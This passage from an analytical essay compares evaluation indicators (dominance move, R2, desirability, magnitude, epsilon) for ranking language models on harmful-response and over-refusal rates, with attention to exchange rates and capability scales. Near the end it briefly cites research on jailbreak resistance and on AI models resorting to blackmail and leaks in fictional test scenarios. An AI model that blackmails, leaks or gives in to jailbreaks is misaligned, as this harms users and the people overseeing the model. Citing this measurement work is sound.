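Because dominance move is a total, it can also grow with the number of points. In the test with shifts of 0.02 and 0.04, the values of 0.160 and 0.320 are exactly eight times the shifts, which is the total distance when eight points move separately. With four such points, the values would have been half as large, even with the same gap between the two curves. The growth has a limit, since a single point can always cover the whole rival set by moving to that set's ideal point.

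Li and Yao intended the measure to reward larger sets. In one of their tests, two sets were equally close to the ideal, equally wide and equally even, but one had 11 points and the other 10. The set of 11 needed a move of 0.164, and the set of 10 needed a move of 0.352. This is a drawback for language models, because an extra point may mean only that someone ran another test.

Adding one point can reverse the ranking of the Fable models. If Anthropic had also published the halfway mixture of Fable 5.1's two configurations, at (2.90, 0.17), Fable 5.1's move would halve to 0.17, because the mixture could cover Fable 5's API point with a small move. Fable 5's move would rise from 0.26 to 0.42, putting Fable 5.1 well ahead without any change to either model. Adding a halfway mixture for Fable 5 as well gives 0.21 for Fable 5.1 and 0.39 for Fable 5, and allowing every possible mixture of each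 model's configurations gives 0.23 and 0.37. Fable 5's lead therefore depends on treating the published configurations as the only ones available.

Lopes and colleagues found another surprising result: dominance move can rate a clustered set of points above one that covers the whole front. They compared two sets of 50 points with an ideal front. One set was very close to the front but clustered in the middle, and the other spanned the whole front at a slightly greater distance. The clustered set scored better, needing a move of 0.249 compared with 0.766 for the wide set. A developer whose configurations all behaved alike could therefore score better than one who offered users a real choice.

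Adding up the gaps doesn't guarantee that every point affects the result either, although the MIP-DoM study says that the indicator considers all the solutions in both sets, with no lack of information. As with epsilon, raising Fable 5.1's harmful-response rate on the API to 100% would leave both values unchanged. Fable 5.1 doesn't use that point to cover Fable 5, and Fable 5 could still cover it with a move of 0.01.

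## Indicators that use preferences or an anchor instead

Dominance move applies a single exchange rate between harmful responses and refusals. But users differ in how much each kind of error matters to them, so another approach lets each user pick the operating point that suits them best and averages the results. This needs no reference point, but an analyst has to choose a distribution of users. Two other indicators are closer to hypervolume. One replaces the reference point with a buyer's uncertain limits on the rates of harmful responses and refusals. The other, magnitude, still uses a reference point, which is called an anchor point.

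### Averaging over users

Suppose a user puts a weight w on harmful responses and 1 − w on over-refusal, with w between 0 and 1. An operating point (h, r) then costs that user wh + (1 − w)r, and the user picks the cheapest point on offer. Carlyle, Fowler and colleagues (2003), in *Quantitative comparison of approximate solution sets for Bi-criteria optimization problems*, introduced the integrated preference functional, which averages the lowest cost over a distribution of weights that the decision maker supplies. Fowler, Kim and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Solution Sets of a Posteriori Solution Techniques for Bi-Criteria Combinatorial Optimization*, tested the linear version. If all weights are equally likely, its value for a set A is

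∫₀¹ min over a in A of [ wa₁ + (1 − w)a₂ ] dw,

and lower is better.

For Fable 5.1, a user pays 5.33w on the API and 0.34 + 0.13w on claude.ai, so the API is cheaper only for weights below 0.065. For Fable 5, the costs are 0.01 + 3.05w and 0.59 − 0.13w, and the API is cheaper up to 0.182. The comparison between the models then depends on w:

| Weight on harmful responses | Choice with Fable 5.1 | Choice with Fable 5 | Cheaper model |
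|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.004 | API | API | Fable 5.1 |
| 0.004 to 0.065 | API | API | Fable 5 |
| 0.065 to 0.113 | claude.ai | API | Fable 5 |
| 0.113 to 0.182 | claude.ai | API | Fable 5.1 |
| 0.182 to 0.962 | claude.ai | claude.ai | Fable 5.1 |
| Above 0.962 | claude.ai | claude.ai | Fable 5 |

Fable 5.1 scores better than Fable 5 for about 85% of weights. Its average score is 0.39, compared with 0.47 for Fable 5, where lower is better. Both figures assume that users can switch freely between claude.ai and the API, but many can't.

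### Why the order reverses

Epsilon and dominance move both put Fable 5 ahead, mainly because Fable 5.1 falls short of Fable 5's API configuration. But only users with a weight below 0.182 would choose that configuration over Fable 5's others, and some of them would still be better off with Fable 5.1. For a user with a weight of 0.15, Fable 5's API configuration scores 0.47 and Fable 5.1 on claude.ai scores 0.36, where lower is better. Fable 5.1 does better here because it has 2.59 points fewer harmful responses, an advantage that epsilon and dominance move ignore because they count only shortfalls.

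No user loses more than 0.14 by having Fable 5.1 instead of Fable 5, and some users gain as much as 0.20.

Mixtures also don't change the linear average. Applying the system prompt to half of all conversations would give each user the average of the two configurations' losses, which is never less than the smaller loss. So a developer can't improve the score by publishing the halfway mixtures that changed the order under epsilon and dominance move.

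The drawback is that a real option can also have no effect on the average cost. The invented model A, with its fourth configuration, has points at (1, 6), (3, 5), (6, 4) and (8, 2). The two middle points lie above the straight line between the end points, so no weight gives either of them the lowest cost. Deleting both would leave the average cost unchanged, although the full set is better in the dominance sense. Optimisation researchers call such points unsupported. A user who wants neither rate above 5% would choose (3, 5), but no linear cost can represent that preference.

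### Which users to average over

Weighting every w equally is a choice. Fowler and colleagues also tried a triangular distribution, which makes w = 0.5 the most likely weight and 0 and 1 the least likely. They reasoned that decision makers usually prefer a good compromise to a solution that is good on only one objective. With that distribution, the average costs are 0.40 for Fable 5.1 and 0.51 for Fable 5, so Fable 5.1's lead grows.

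The result reverses if customers care mainly about refusals. If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, Fable 5 has an average loss of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lower average loss until the upper limit of the weights reaches about 0.185.

Fowler and colleagues tested their indicator on two genetic algorithms that scheduled 100 jobs on five machines. In 3,600 comparisons, one algorithm won 62% with equal weights and 63% with triangular weights. They also plotted 20 of the comparisons. In 13 of them, one algorithm's solutions were visibly better throughout, and the indicator ranked that algorithm higher every time. This is a lenient test, because any indicator that respects dominance should pass it. In the other seven, the two sets of solutions crossed, and different versions of the indicator sometimes ranked different algorithms higher.

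### R2 and its ideal point

R2, which Hansen and Jaszkiewicz proposed in 1998, averages over users in the same way but usually with a different cost. It measures each rate from an ideal point z, multiplies by the weights and keeps only the larger result. This is the weighted Tchebycheff cost:

R2(A) = ∫₀¹ min over a in A of [ max( w(a₁ − z₁), (1 − w)(a₂ − z₂) ) ] dw.

The order of operations matters. *Exact and Fast Subset Selection Algorithms for the Bi-objective Integral R2 Indicator* (2026) explains that one picks the best point for each weight before integrating.

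Unsupported points count under the Tchebycheff function. *Quantitative Comparison of Approximate Solution Sets for Multicriteria Optimization Problems* (Bozkurt, Fowler and colleagues, 2010) extended the integrated preference functional to Tchebycheff functions for that reason. In the example above, a user with w = 0.6 gets a value of 2.0 for (3, 5), the larger of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The values for (1, 6) and (8, 2) are 2.4 and 4.8, so (3, 5) has the lowest value and is the best of the three for this user.

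For error rates, (0, 0) is a natural ideal point because no rate can be negative, and it stays fixed when an analyst adds another model. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024) argue in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator* that an ideal point is often easier to find than a bad point, and give machine learning loss functions as an example. The resulting scores are sensible at the extremes. A model that refuses everything and a model that helps with everything each score 50, and a model at (100, 100) scores 75. Hypervolume measured from (100, 100) gives all three a score of zero.

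The averages for the four Claude models with two operating points, using equal weighting and an ideal point of (0, 0), are:

| Model | Linear cost | Tchebycheff cost (R2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Fable 5 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.04 | 0.71 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first under both the linear and Tchebycheff costs, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 swap places. On claude.ai, Opus 5 has a harmful-response rate of 1.46% and an over-refusal rate of 0.47%, while Sonnet 5's rates are 0.80% and 1.54%. At equal weights, Opus 5 has the lower linear cost because its rates have the smaller sum. The Tchebycheff cost counts only the worse rate, so for most users Opus 5's low over-refusal rate doesn't make up for its harmful responses. The order of these two models therefore depends on whether a good result on one rate can compensate for a bad result on the other.

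### Finite weights and distant ideals

Until recently, researchers almost always computed R2 from a finite list of weights. *Preference Articulation by Means of the R2 Indicator* (Wagner, Trautmann and Brockhoff, 2013), for example, defines it as the mean of the lowest costs over N weights. This is easy to compute but can miss real differences. With the three weights 0, 0.5 and 1, Fable 5.1 scores (0 + 0.235 + 0.47)/3 = 0.235. Its score would be the same if its over-refusal rate on claude.ai rose from 0.34% to 0.47%, because the lowest cost at each of the three weights would not change.

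Schäpermeier and Kerschke showed that the integral version doesn't have this problem. Any new point that no existing point weakly dominates is the best for some range of weights, so adding it lowers the score. This makes it fully Pareto-compliant, like hypervolume. They also derived a method for computing the integral exactly with two objectives. The method sorts the points, finds the weights at which the best point changes or the larger of its two weighted objective values switches, and adds up the integrals between those weights. On their test problem, about 1,000 weights were enough for a good approximation.

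Because R2 is fully compliant, adding a mixture of a model's configurations improves its score, unlike with the linear average. Adding the halfway mixture of Fable 5.1's configurations would lower the model's R2 score from 0.296 to 0.291, and lower is better.

*Computing the Integral R2 Indicator by Perspective Mapping and Box Decomposition* (2026), which extends the integral to more objectives, requires an ideal point that is strictly better than every point on every objective. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate on the API is 0.00%, so (0, 0) is not strictly better on that objective. This causes no problem with two rates, because the weighted value of Fable 5.1's point is 5.33w.

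An analyst could meet the requirement by moving the ideal point below zero. Optimisation researchers often use such a "utopian" point, but it can change the result:

| Ideal point | R2 of Fable 5.1 | R2 of Fable 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.296 | 0.348 | Fable 5.1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.006 | 1.021 | Fable 5.1 |
| (−10, −10) | 7.6953 | 7.6945 | Fable 5 |

When the ideal point is far away, distances from it are nearly equal, so the weights determine which objective counts. Users with w below about 0.5 consider almost only over-refusal, and the rest consider almost only harmful responses. R2 then depends mainly on the sum of each model's lowest over-refusal rate and lowest harmful-response rate, which is 0.47 for both models. Hypervolume has the same weakness when its reference point is at (100, 100).

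Wagner and colleagues use the ideal point to express preferences. Each weight corresponds to a direction from the ideal point on the chart, so moving this point changes the part of the front that R2 rewards. In their example, moving it from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1) considerably narrowed that part. They could also narrow it by leaving out extreme weights, or favour the ends of the front by packing more weights near 0 and 1. With evenly spread weights, the best sets for R2 concentrate more in the middle of the front than those for hypervolume.

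*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) says that researchers adopted uniform weights mostly for convenience. It also shows that hypervolume and inverted generational distance are averages of this general kind, with other cost functions, so hypervolume can also be read as an average over users.

### The chance of satisfying a buyer

Suppose a buyer accepts a configuration only if its harmful-response rate and over-refusal rate are each within a set limit. An analyst who knows both limits can check whether a model has an acceptable configuration. If the limits are uncertain, the analyst can calculate the probability that at least one configuration is acceptable.

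Emmerich, Deutz and Yevseyeva (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Portfolio Selection in Multicriteria Group Decision Making*, describe such an indicator, which they had introduced in 2014. It uses desirability functions, which convert each objective into a number from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully satisfactory). One common type, by Derringer and Suich, needs three parameters. Adapted to an error rate y, it equals 1 up to a satisfactory level s, 0 from an unacceptable level u, and

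((u − y)/(u − s))ˡ

in between, where l controls the shape of the decline. Harrington's type is a smooth curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1.

Emmerich and colleagues interpret the desirability of a rate as the probability that the buyer would accept it if nothing else mattered. If the two limits are independent, the probability of accepting a configuration is the product of its two desirabilities. For a set of configurations, the analyst replaces each rate with its desirability and computes the hypervolume of the resulting points, measured from (0, 0). This area is the probability that the buyer accepts at least one configuration in the set.

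For example, take a buyer whose limit averages 2% for harmful responses and 0.5% for over-refusal. Assume that both limits follow exponential distributions, so that the chance of a limit being at least y is e^(−y/2) for harmful responses and e^(−y/0.5) for over-refusal. The probabilities of acceptance are:

| Configuration | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
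| Fable 5.1, API | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5, API | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

A lenient buyer might accept both configurations of a model, so adding their probabilities would count that buyer twice. After subtracting the overlap, Fable 5.1 has a 43% chance of satisfying the buyer and Fable 5 has a 39% chance. If the average limit for harmful responses is 5% instead of 2%, Fable 5 has the higher chance, at 65% compared with 63% for Fable 5.1.

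The method also works for groups. If two people with the first buyer's distribution of limits must independently accept the same configuration, the chance of success drops to 16% for Fable 5.1 and 10% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1's relative lead grows because its claude.ai configuration is acceptable on both rates more often than any other, while Fable 5's chances are split between two configurations that are each acceptable less often.

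The exponential distributions have no upper limit, so this calculation has no reference point. They also give every possible pair of limits some probability, which makes the indicator strictly compliant. Derringer and Suich's functions don't guarantee strict compliance, because an improvement from one unacceptable rate to another doesn't raise the score.

Ordinary hypervolume is the special case in which a buyer's limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to H and from 0 to R. Divided by H × R, it is the probability of satisfying that buyer. An analyst who uses (100, 100) as the reference point therefore assumes a buyer with an even chance of tolerating harmful answers to more than half of harmful requests. Nearly every such buyer would accept either Fable model, so both score about 99.5% of the maximum from that point.

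Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) used a similar calculation in *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*, giving some parts of the dominated region more weight than others. If the weights form a probability distribution, an analyst can draw random points from it and calculate the share that a set dominates. In the buyer example, each point is a pair of limits. When the distribution covers the whole chart, as a bell curve around a preferred point does, the analyst doesn't have to set the region's edges. Auger and colleagues applied this to problems with up to 25 objectives, for which exact hypervolume takes too long to compute.

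Probabilities are easier than areas to discuss with a buyer, but the assumption that a buyer's limits are independent may be wrong. For example, a hospital might be strict about both refusals and harmful responses, and a security firm that needs few refusals might accept more harmful responses in return.

### Magnitude and its anchor point

*The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* (Emmerich, April 2026) proposes magnitude as a different measure of the dominated region. Magnitude comes from category theory and geometry, where it generalizes the number of points in a set. Two points a distance d apart have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e^(−d)), which is close to 1 when they almost coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart. A line segment of length L has a magnitude of 1 + L/2.

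If distances are measured along the axes and added, as in dominance move, the magnitude of a rectangle is the product of the magnitudes of its sides:

(1 + a/2)(1 + b/2) = 1 + (a + b)/2 + ab/4.

Emmerich showed that a similar formula holds for the whole region that a set dominates. With two objectives,

magnitude = 1 + (X + Y)/2 + HV/4,

where HV is the hypervolume and X and Y are the region's greatest width and height. He works with objectives to be maximized and measures from an anchor point that is worse than all the points under comparison. For the points (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 1) with an anchor at (0, 0), X is 5, Y is 3 and HV is 9, so the magnitude is 1 + 4 + 9/4 = 29/4.

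Magnitude is strictly compliant because enlarging the dominated region never reduces any term and always increases at least one. Unlike hypervolume, it also counts points on the edge of the region. With the anchor at (5.33, 0.59), for example, Fable 5.1's API configuration adds no area, but it increases the region's height from 0.25 to 0.59 and adds 0.17 to the magnitude.

This credit makes magnitude favour extreme points. Emmerich studied a straight front from (4, 0) to (0, 4) with an anchor at (0, 0). The best set for hypervolume leaves a gap at each end. The best set for magnitude includes both ends when it has three or more points, but Emmerich's finding that it always does is wrong for two. The two end points have a magnitude of 5, since they dominate no area, while (10/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 10/3) have a magnitude of 5.33. The exception matters for language models because many have only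 two published points.

Emmerich acknowledges that users who care only about area may see the credit for edge points as a bias. Magnitude also can't be read directly as a probability, as hypervolume can. Computing magnitude takes little extra work with two objectives, but the number of terms roughly doubles with each added objective.

The anchor point is a reference point under another name, and someone still has to choose where to put it. For rates, with an anchor at (H, R), the width X is H minus the model's lowest harmful-response rate, and the height Y is R minus its lowest over-refusal rate, so X + Y is H + R minus the sum of the two lowest rates. The two lowest rates sum to 0.47 for both Fable models, so the terms in X + Y cancel and the difference in magnitude is exactly a quarter of the difference in hypervolume. With an anchor at (10, 10), Fable 5 leads in magnitude by 34.21 to 34.18,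 and for any other anchor the order is the same as under hypervolume.

The extra terms cancel for the two Fable models only because of a coincidence in their published figures. Opus 5's lowest rates add up to 1.55, so in a comparison with Opus 5 these terms would give either Fable model an advantage of 0.54, wherever the anchor is.

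## Units, scales and exchange rates

The epsilon indicator and dominance move rank models without a reference point, but they still need an exchange rate between harmful responses and over-refusal. This rate, k, is the number of percentage points of harmful responses that count as much as one percentage point of over-refusal. Both original formulas set k to 1, though this is easier to miss in the epsilon indicator than in dominance move.

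### Why both indicators need an exchange rate

The argument has three premises.

1. Both indicators combine gaps on different rates. For each pair of points, epsilon keeps the larger gap, while dominance move adds the gaps.
2. Changing the unit of one rate can change the result. A gap of 0.33 points in over-refusal is smaller than a gap of 2.27 points in harmful responses if k is 1, but larger if k is 10.
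3. Dominance doesn't determine the right unit. It uses only the order of the models on each rate, and multiplying every over-refusal rate by 10 leaves that order as it was.

So the ranking of two incomparable sets can depend on k, and neither the data nor dominance supplies a value for it.

The epsilon values for the two Fable models, 0.33 and 0.25, are not an exception to the first premise, even though both are gaps in over-refusal. The formula yields 0.33 only after a comparison with 2.27, the gap in harmful responses between the two models' API points, and 0.33 is the smaller of the two only if k is below 6.9.

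The two rates don't share a unit, because they are percentages of different things. If a model gets 1,000 benign requests for every harmful one, one point of over-refusal affects 1,000 times as many requests as one point of harmful responses. With that traffic, setting k to 1 makes one harmful answer count as much as 1,000 needless refusals, and setting k to 10 makes it count as much as 100.

Zitzler and colleagues assume that all objectives are equally important, meaning that nobody knows anything further about the problem. But not knowing an exchange rate is different from knowing that it is 1. Li and colleagues give an example from software engineering in which a program picks features for a product. A valid combination of features matters more than a cheap one, so an indicator that weights the two aims equally can favour cheap but invalid products.

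Verdicts of dominance hold at any exchange rate, so both Fable models remain better than Sonnet 5 whatever k is.

### Where the order flips

For any k between 0.1 and 200, Fable 5.1's epsilon value is the smaller of 0.33k and 2.27, and Fable 5's is the smaller of 0.25k and 2.59. Fable 5 has the lower and therefore better value until 0.25k reaches 2.27, at k = 9.1. The same calculation for dominance move gives 0.26k = 2.28, so the order flips at k = 8.8. In points of harmful responses, the values are:

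| k | Epsilon, Fable 5.1 | Epsilon, Fable 5 | Dominance move, Fable 5.1 | Dominance move, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | **0.25** | 0.34 | **0.26** |
| 5 | 1.65 | **1.25** | 1.66 | **1.30** |
| 9 | 2.27 | **2.25** | **2.28** | 2.34 |
| 10 | **2.27** | 2.50 | **2.28** | 2.60 |
| 20 | **2.27** | 2.59 | **2.28** | 2.79 |

Once refusals are weighted heavily enough, Fable 5.1's API point, which has no refusals, best covers Fable 5's API point. Fable 5.1's shortfall then stops growing at 2.27, while the penalty for Fable 5's extra refusals on claude.ai keeps growing.

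Changing k can reverse even a lopsided result. At k = 1, Fable 5 falls short of Opus 5 by only 0.12 in over-refusal, while Opus 5 falls short of Fable 5 by 1.00 in harmful responses. Because k multiplies gaps in over-refusal, Fable 5's shortfall grows with k, and Opus 5 moves ahead at k = 8.3. Fable 5's shortfall stops growing at 1.60. From k = 12.5, Opus 5's largest shortfall is instead a 0.08-point gap in over-refusal on the API, which also grows with k. Opus 5 falls behind again at k = 20, when this weighted gap passes 1.60. Dominance move, by contrast, puts Fable 5 ahead of Opus 5 for every k.

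Raising k helps Fable 5.1 under epsilon and dominance move, but it helps Fable 5 under the average over users. With equally likely weights and k at 1, Fable 5.1 has the better average. If an analyst multiplies the over-refusal rates by k before averaging, Fable 5 overtakes it at about k = 7.9. This is because a higher k makes more users choose the API, where Fable 5 gives harmful responses 2.27 points less often and refuses only 0.01 points more often.

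### Scaling by the observed range

Optimisation researchers often deal with unequal units by rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1. Karl and colleagues recommend this and complain that most papers on tuning machine-learning models ignore the issue or handle it ad hoc. When the true limits are unknown, they suggest estimating them from all the points already evaluated or only from those that no other point dominates.

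In the two Fable sets, harmful-response rates run from 0.46 to 5.33, a range of 4.87, and over-refusal rates run from 0 to 0.59. Dividing each rate by its range makes 0.59 points of over-refusal count as much as 4.87 points of harmful responses, so k is 4.87/0.59, or about 8.3. This is close to the values at which the order flips, and Fable 5 still leads, but only by 0.42 to 0.47 on epsilon and 0.44 to 0.47 on dominance move.

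Normalizing therefore sets an exchange rate that depends on which models the analyst includes. Adding Sonnet 5, which refuses 1.54% of benign requests on claude.ai, lowers the exchange rate, k, to about 3.2 and puts Fable 5 comfortably ahead. Adding an invented model at (20, 0.5) to the two Fable models instead raises k to about 33 and puts Fable 5.1 ahead. The Fable models' own results are the same in both cases, and the Fable models beat both added models.

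Estimating the range from undominated points alone would prevent both of these shifts, but a strong new model could still change the range. Using the natural limits of a percentage, 0 and 100, would keep the range fixed but return k to 1.

If an analyst multiplies every over-refusal rate and the reference point's over-refusal coordinate by k, every rectangle becomes k times as tall, so all hypervolumes change by the same factor and the order stays the same. Karl and colleagues warn that unequal scales may bias hypervolume towards some objectives, but rescaling can change the order only if the reference point isn't rescaled too. For example, Fable 5 leads with a reference point of (20, 20). If the analyst multiplies over-refusal by 10 and keeps (20, 20), the reference point corresponds to (20, 2) in the old units, and Fable 5.1 leads.

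Hypervolume needs no separate exchange rate, but only because the reference point has its own units. If an analyst normalizes first and then always uses (1.1, 1.1), the observed range determines the reference point.

### Ratios, logarithms and log-odds

The multiplicative version of epsilon has no units. It is the smallest number by which you can multiply all of set B's rates so that set A weakly dominates B. Multiplying every over-refusal rate by k doesn't affect the result, because k cancels in each ratio.

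This version counts equal proportional changes equally, so its exchange rate varies from point to point. At Fable 5's claude.ai point, (0.46, 0.59), one point of over-refusal counts as much as 0.78 points of harmful responses. At its API point, (3.06, 0.01), one point of over-refusal counts as much as 306 points of harmful responses. Few users would want their priorities to change that much between two products.

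Zeros cause a more immediate problem. Anthropic reports 0% over-refusal for Fable 5.1 on the API, and no factor turns 0 into Fable 5's 0.01. Fable 5's multiplicative shortfall is therefore infinite, while Fable 5.1's is 1.74. An analyst could replace the 0 with a small positive number, but then that number decides the order:

| Value used in place of 0% | Shortfall of Fable 5.1 | Shortfall of Fable 5 |
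|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.742 | **1.735** |
| 0.005% | **1.742** | 2 |
| 0.001% | **1.742** | 10 |

Taking logarithms of the rates doesn't help, because additive epsilon then equals the logarithm of multiplicative epsilon, and the logarithm of a zero rate is minus infinity.

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), fix another weakness of ratios. Cutting a harmful-response rate from 2% to 1% halves it, but raises the harmless-response rate by only about 1%, from 98% to 99%. A comparison of ratios therefore depends on which rate a developer publishes. The change in log-odds is the same size for both rates. But log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so rates need a floor above 0% and a ceiling below 100% before they are converted.

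*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which combines benchmark results into a capability scale, sets accuracies below 0.5% to 0.5% and those above 99.5% to 99.5% before taking log-odds. The same floor would be far too coarse for the Fable models because five of their eight published rates are below 0.5%. Fable 5.1's claude.ai point would become (0.5, 0.5), while Fable 5's points would become (0.5, 0.59) and (3.06, 0.5). Fable 5.1 would then appear to dominate Fable 5, although the two are incomparable.

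### What arithmetic each axis allows

Safety and helpfulness scores come in several forms besides rates, and they don't all support the same calculations. Dominance needs only the order of the scores. Hypervolume, dominance move and additive epsilon also need meaningful differences, so that a step from 1 to 2 represents the same change as a step from 3 to 4. Multiplicative epsilon needs meaningful ratios, and therefore a true zero.

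| Axis | Order | Differences | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response and over-refusal rates | Yes | Yes | Yes, if above zero |
| Grades, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Win rates | With the same opponent | With the same opponent | With the same opponent |
| Elo ratings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward-model scores | Yes | Within one reward model | No |
| Capability indices | Yes | Within one fit | No |

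Grades are the easiest to misuse, because they look like numbers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ranks 26 small language models by their average safety score, with an automated judge giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose 60% of one model's answers score 1 and the rest score 0, while another model has 30% at 1, 50% at 0.5 and 20% at 0. The averages are 0.60 and 0.55. If the middle grade were worth 0.7, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.65, and the second model would rank higher. OpenAI's average helpfulness grades, which run from 1 to 4, have the same weakness. One remedy is to report the share of answers at or above each grade, which turns the grades into rates.

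Elo ratings summarize many head-to-head comparisons. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%, whether the two models are at 1,000 and 1,100 or at 1,400 and 1,500. The starting level is arbitrary, so a model at 1,500 isn't 50% better than one at 1,000. Scores from reward models trained on pairwise comparisons of answers also have no natural zero, and each reward model has its own unit.

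A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives model m's expected score on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The log-odds of the score are therefore α_b(C_m − D_b). Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. So does dividing them all by a constant and multiplying every α_b by it. The data can't determine the origin or the unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by convention, setting the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1.

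Other scales use different conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. It calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" but considers differences meaningful. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) puts the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and uses ten points per unit of log-odds. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also uses an arbitrary origin and unit for capability, but neither affects its price index.

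The choice of an arbitrary unit matters when a calculation weighs capability against something else. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measures gaps in capability across thousands of academic papers and repeats its analysis on other scales. Its main results kept the same direction, but a threshold of 12 points on Epoch's index became 94.7 Elo points on one alternative scale and 5.0 points on another. An analyst who added capability gaps to harmful-response rates would give capability about eight times as much weight by switching from Epoch's index to Elo.

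### Capability against harmful responses

Anthropic's September system card contains the figures for such a comparison. Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch's index from internal benchmark results. Higher is better on the index, and lower is better for harmful responses on the API:

| Model | Capability index | 95% interval | Harmful-response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 2.91 |
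| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 3.66 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 5.33 |

Among the three models, the more capable ones give more harmful responses, so none dominates another. This depends on the order of the capability index values, which is uncertain because their intervals overlap widely. If Mythos 5, which gives the fewest harmful responses, were at least as capable as the other two, it would dominate both.

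Epsilon can rank the models only after someone decides how many points of harmful responses one index point is worth. Mythos 5.1 is 2.42 points worse than Mythos 5 on harmful responses, and Mythos 5 is 2.52 points worse than Mythos 5.1 on the index. If one index point is worth one point of harmful responses, Mythos 5.1 is slightly ahead. If it is worth less than 0.96 points, Mythos 5 is ahead.

The one-for-one rate depends on an arbitrary choice of units. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of 0.84 that becomes 20 points under Epoch's convention. In the original units, Mythos 5's shortfall would be only about 0.11, and a one-for-one rate would put it well ahead of Mythos 5.1. Ratios depend on where the scale puts zero. Mythos 5.1's index value is 1.6% higher than Mythos 5's, but it would be 8.6% higher if the scale put Claude 3.5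 Sonnet at 0 instead of 130.

Anthropic also refits the whole index for each report, as it adds models and updates the benchmarks, so new values don't exactly match old ones. Its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's either. Epoch scores Claude Fable 5, the general-use counterpart of Mythos 5, at 162.48, which is 3.02 points above Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5. That difference is larger than the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

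A more concrete unit would at least make the exchange rate easier to discuss. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts Epoch's index with time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Time horizons are easier to interpret, while Epoch's index can combine more benchmarks. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that is still true, and also applies to Anthropic's version of the index, the 2.52-point difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would mean tasks about 40% longer. A buyer could then ask whether that increase in task length is worth 2.42 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests, although the conversion is too rough to settle a close case.

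### How closely safety scores track capability

A separate capability axis is useful only if it doesn't largely repeat the safety axis. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far safety benchmarks measure general capability under another name. They built a capability score from 12 benchmarks, using the single direction along which models differed most, and correlated it with safety scores across chat models. They used rank correlations, which need only order, so the arbitrary unit of the capability score didn't matter. With higher scores meaning safer behaviour, some of the results were:

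| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral norms) | 82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −28 to −43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −67 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The benchmarks that tracked capability mostly tested knowledge. Jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into complying with harmful requests, are closer to measuring a harmful-response rate, and more capable models tended to do worse on them.

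Newer studies find weaker links, and not always in the same direction. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between Elo ratings and safety in tests of models acting as agents. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found fewer successful attacks where a model scored higher on a general knowledge test (r = −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed average differences between models and between languages, so a model's general ability in a language didn't explain its safety in that language.

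*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the correlation between capability and safety depends on which models a study includes. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With later additions, for totals of 40 and 41 models, the correlations were −0.16 and +0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues found the opposite sign for jailbreaks, using different models and attacks. The correlation between two safety benchmarks also went from −0.64 with seven models, an apparent trade-off, to +0.02 with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

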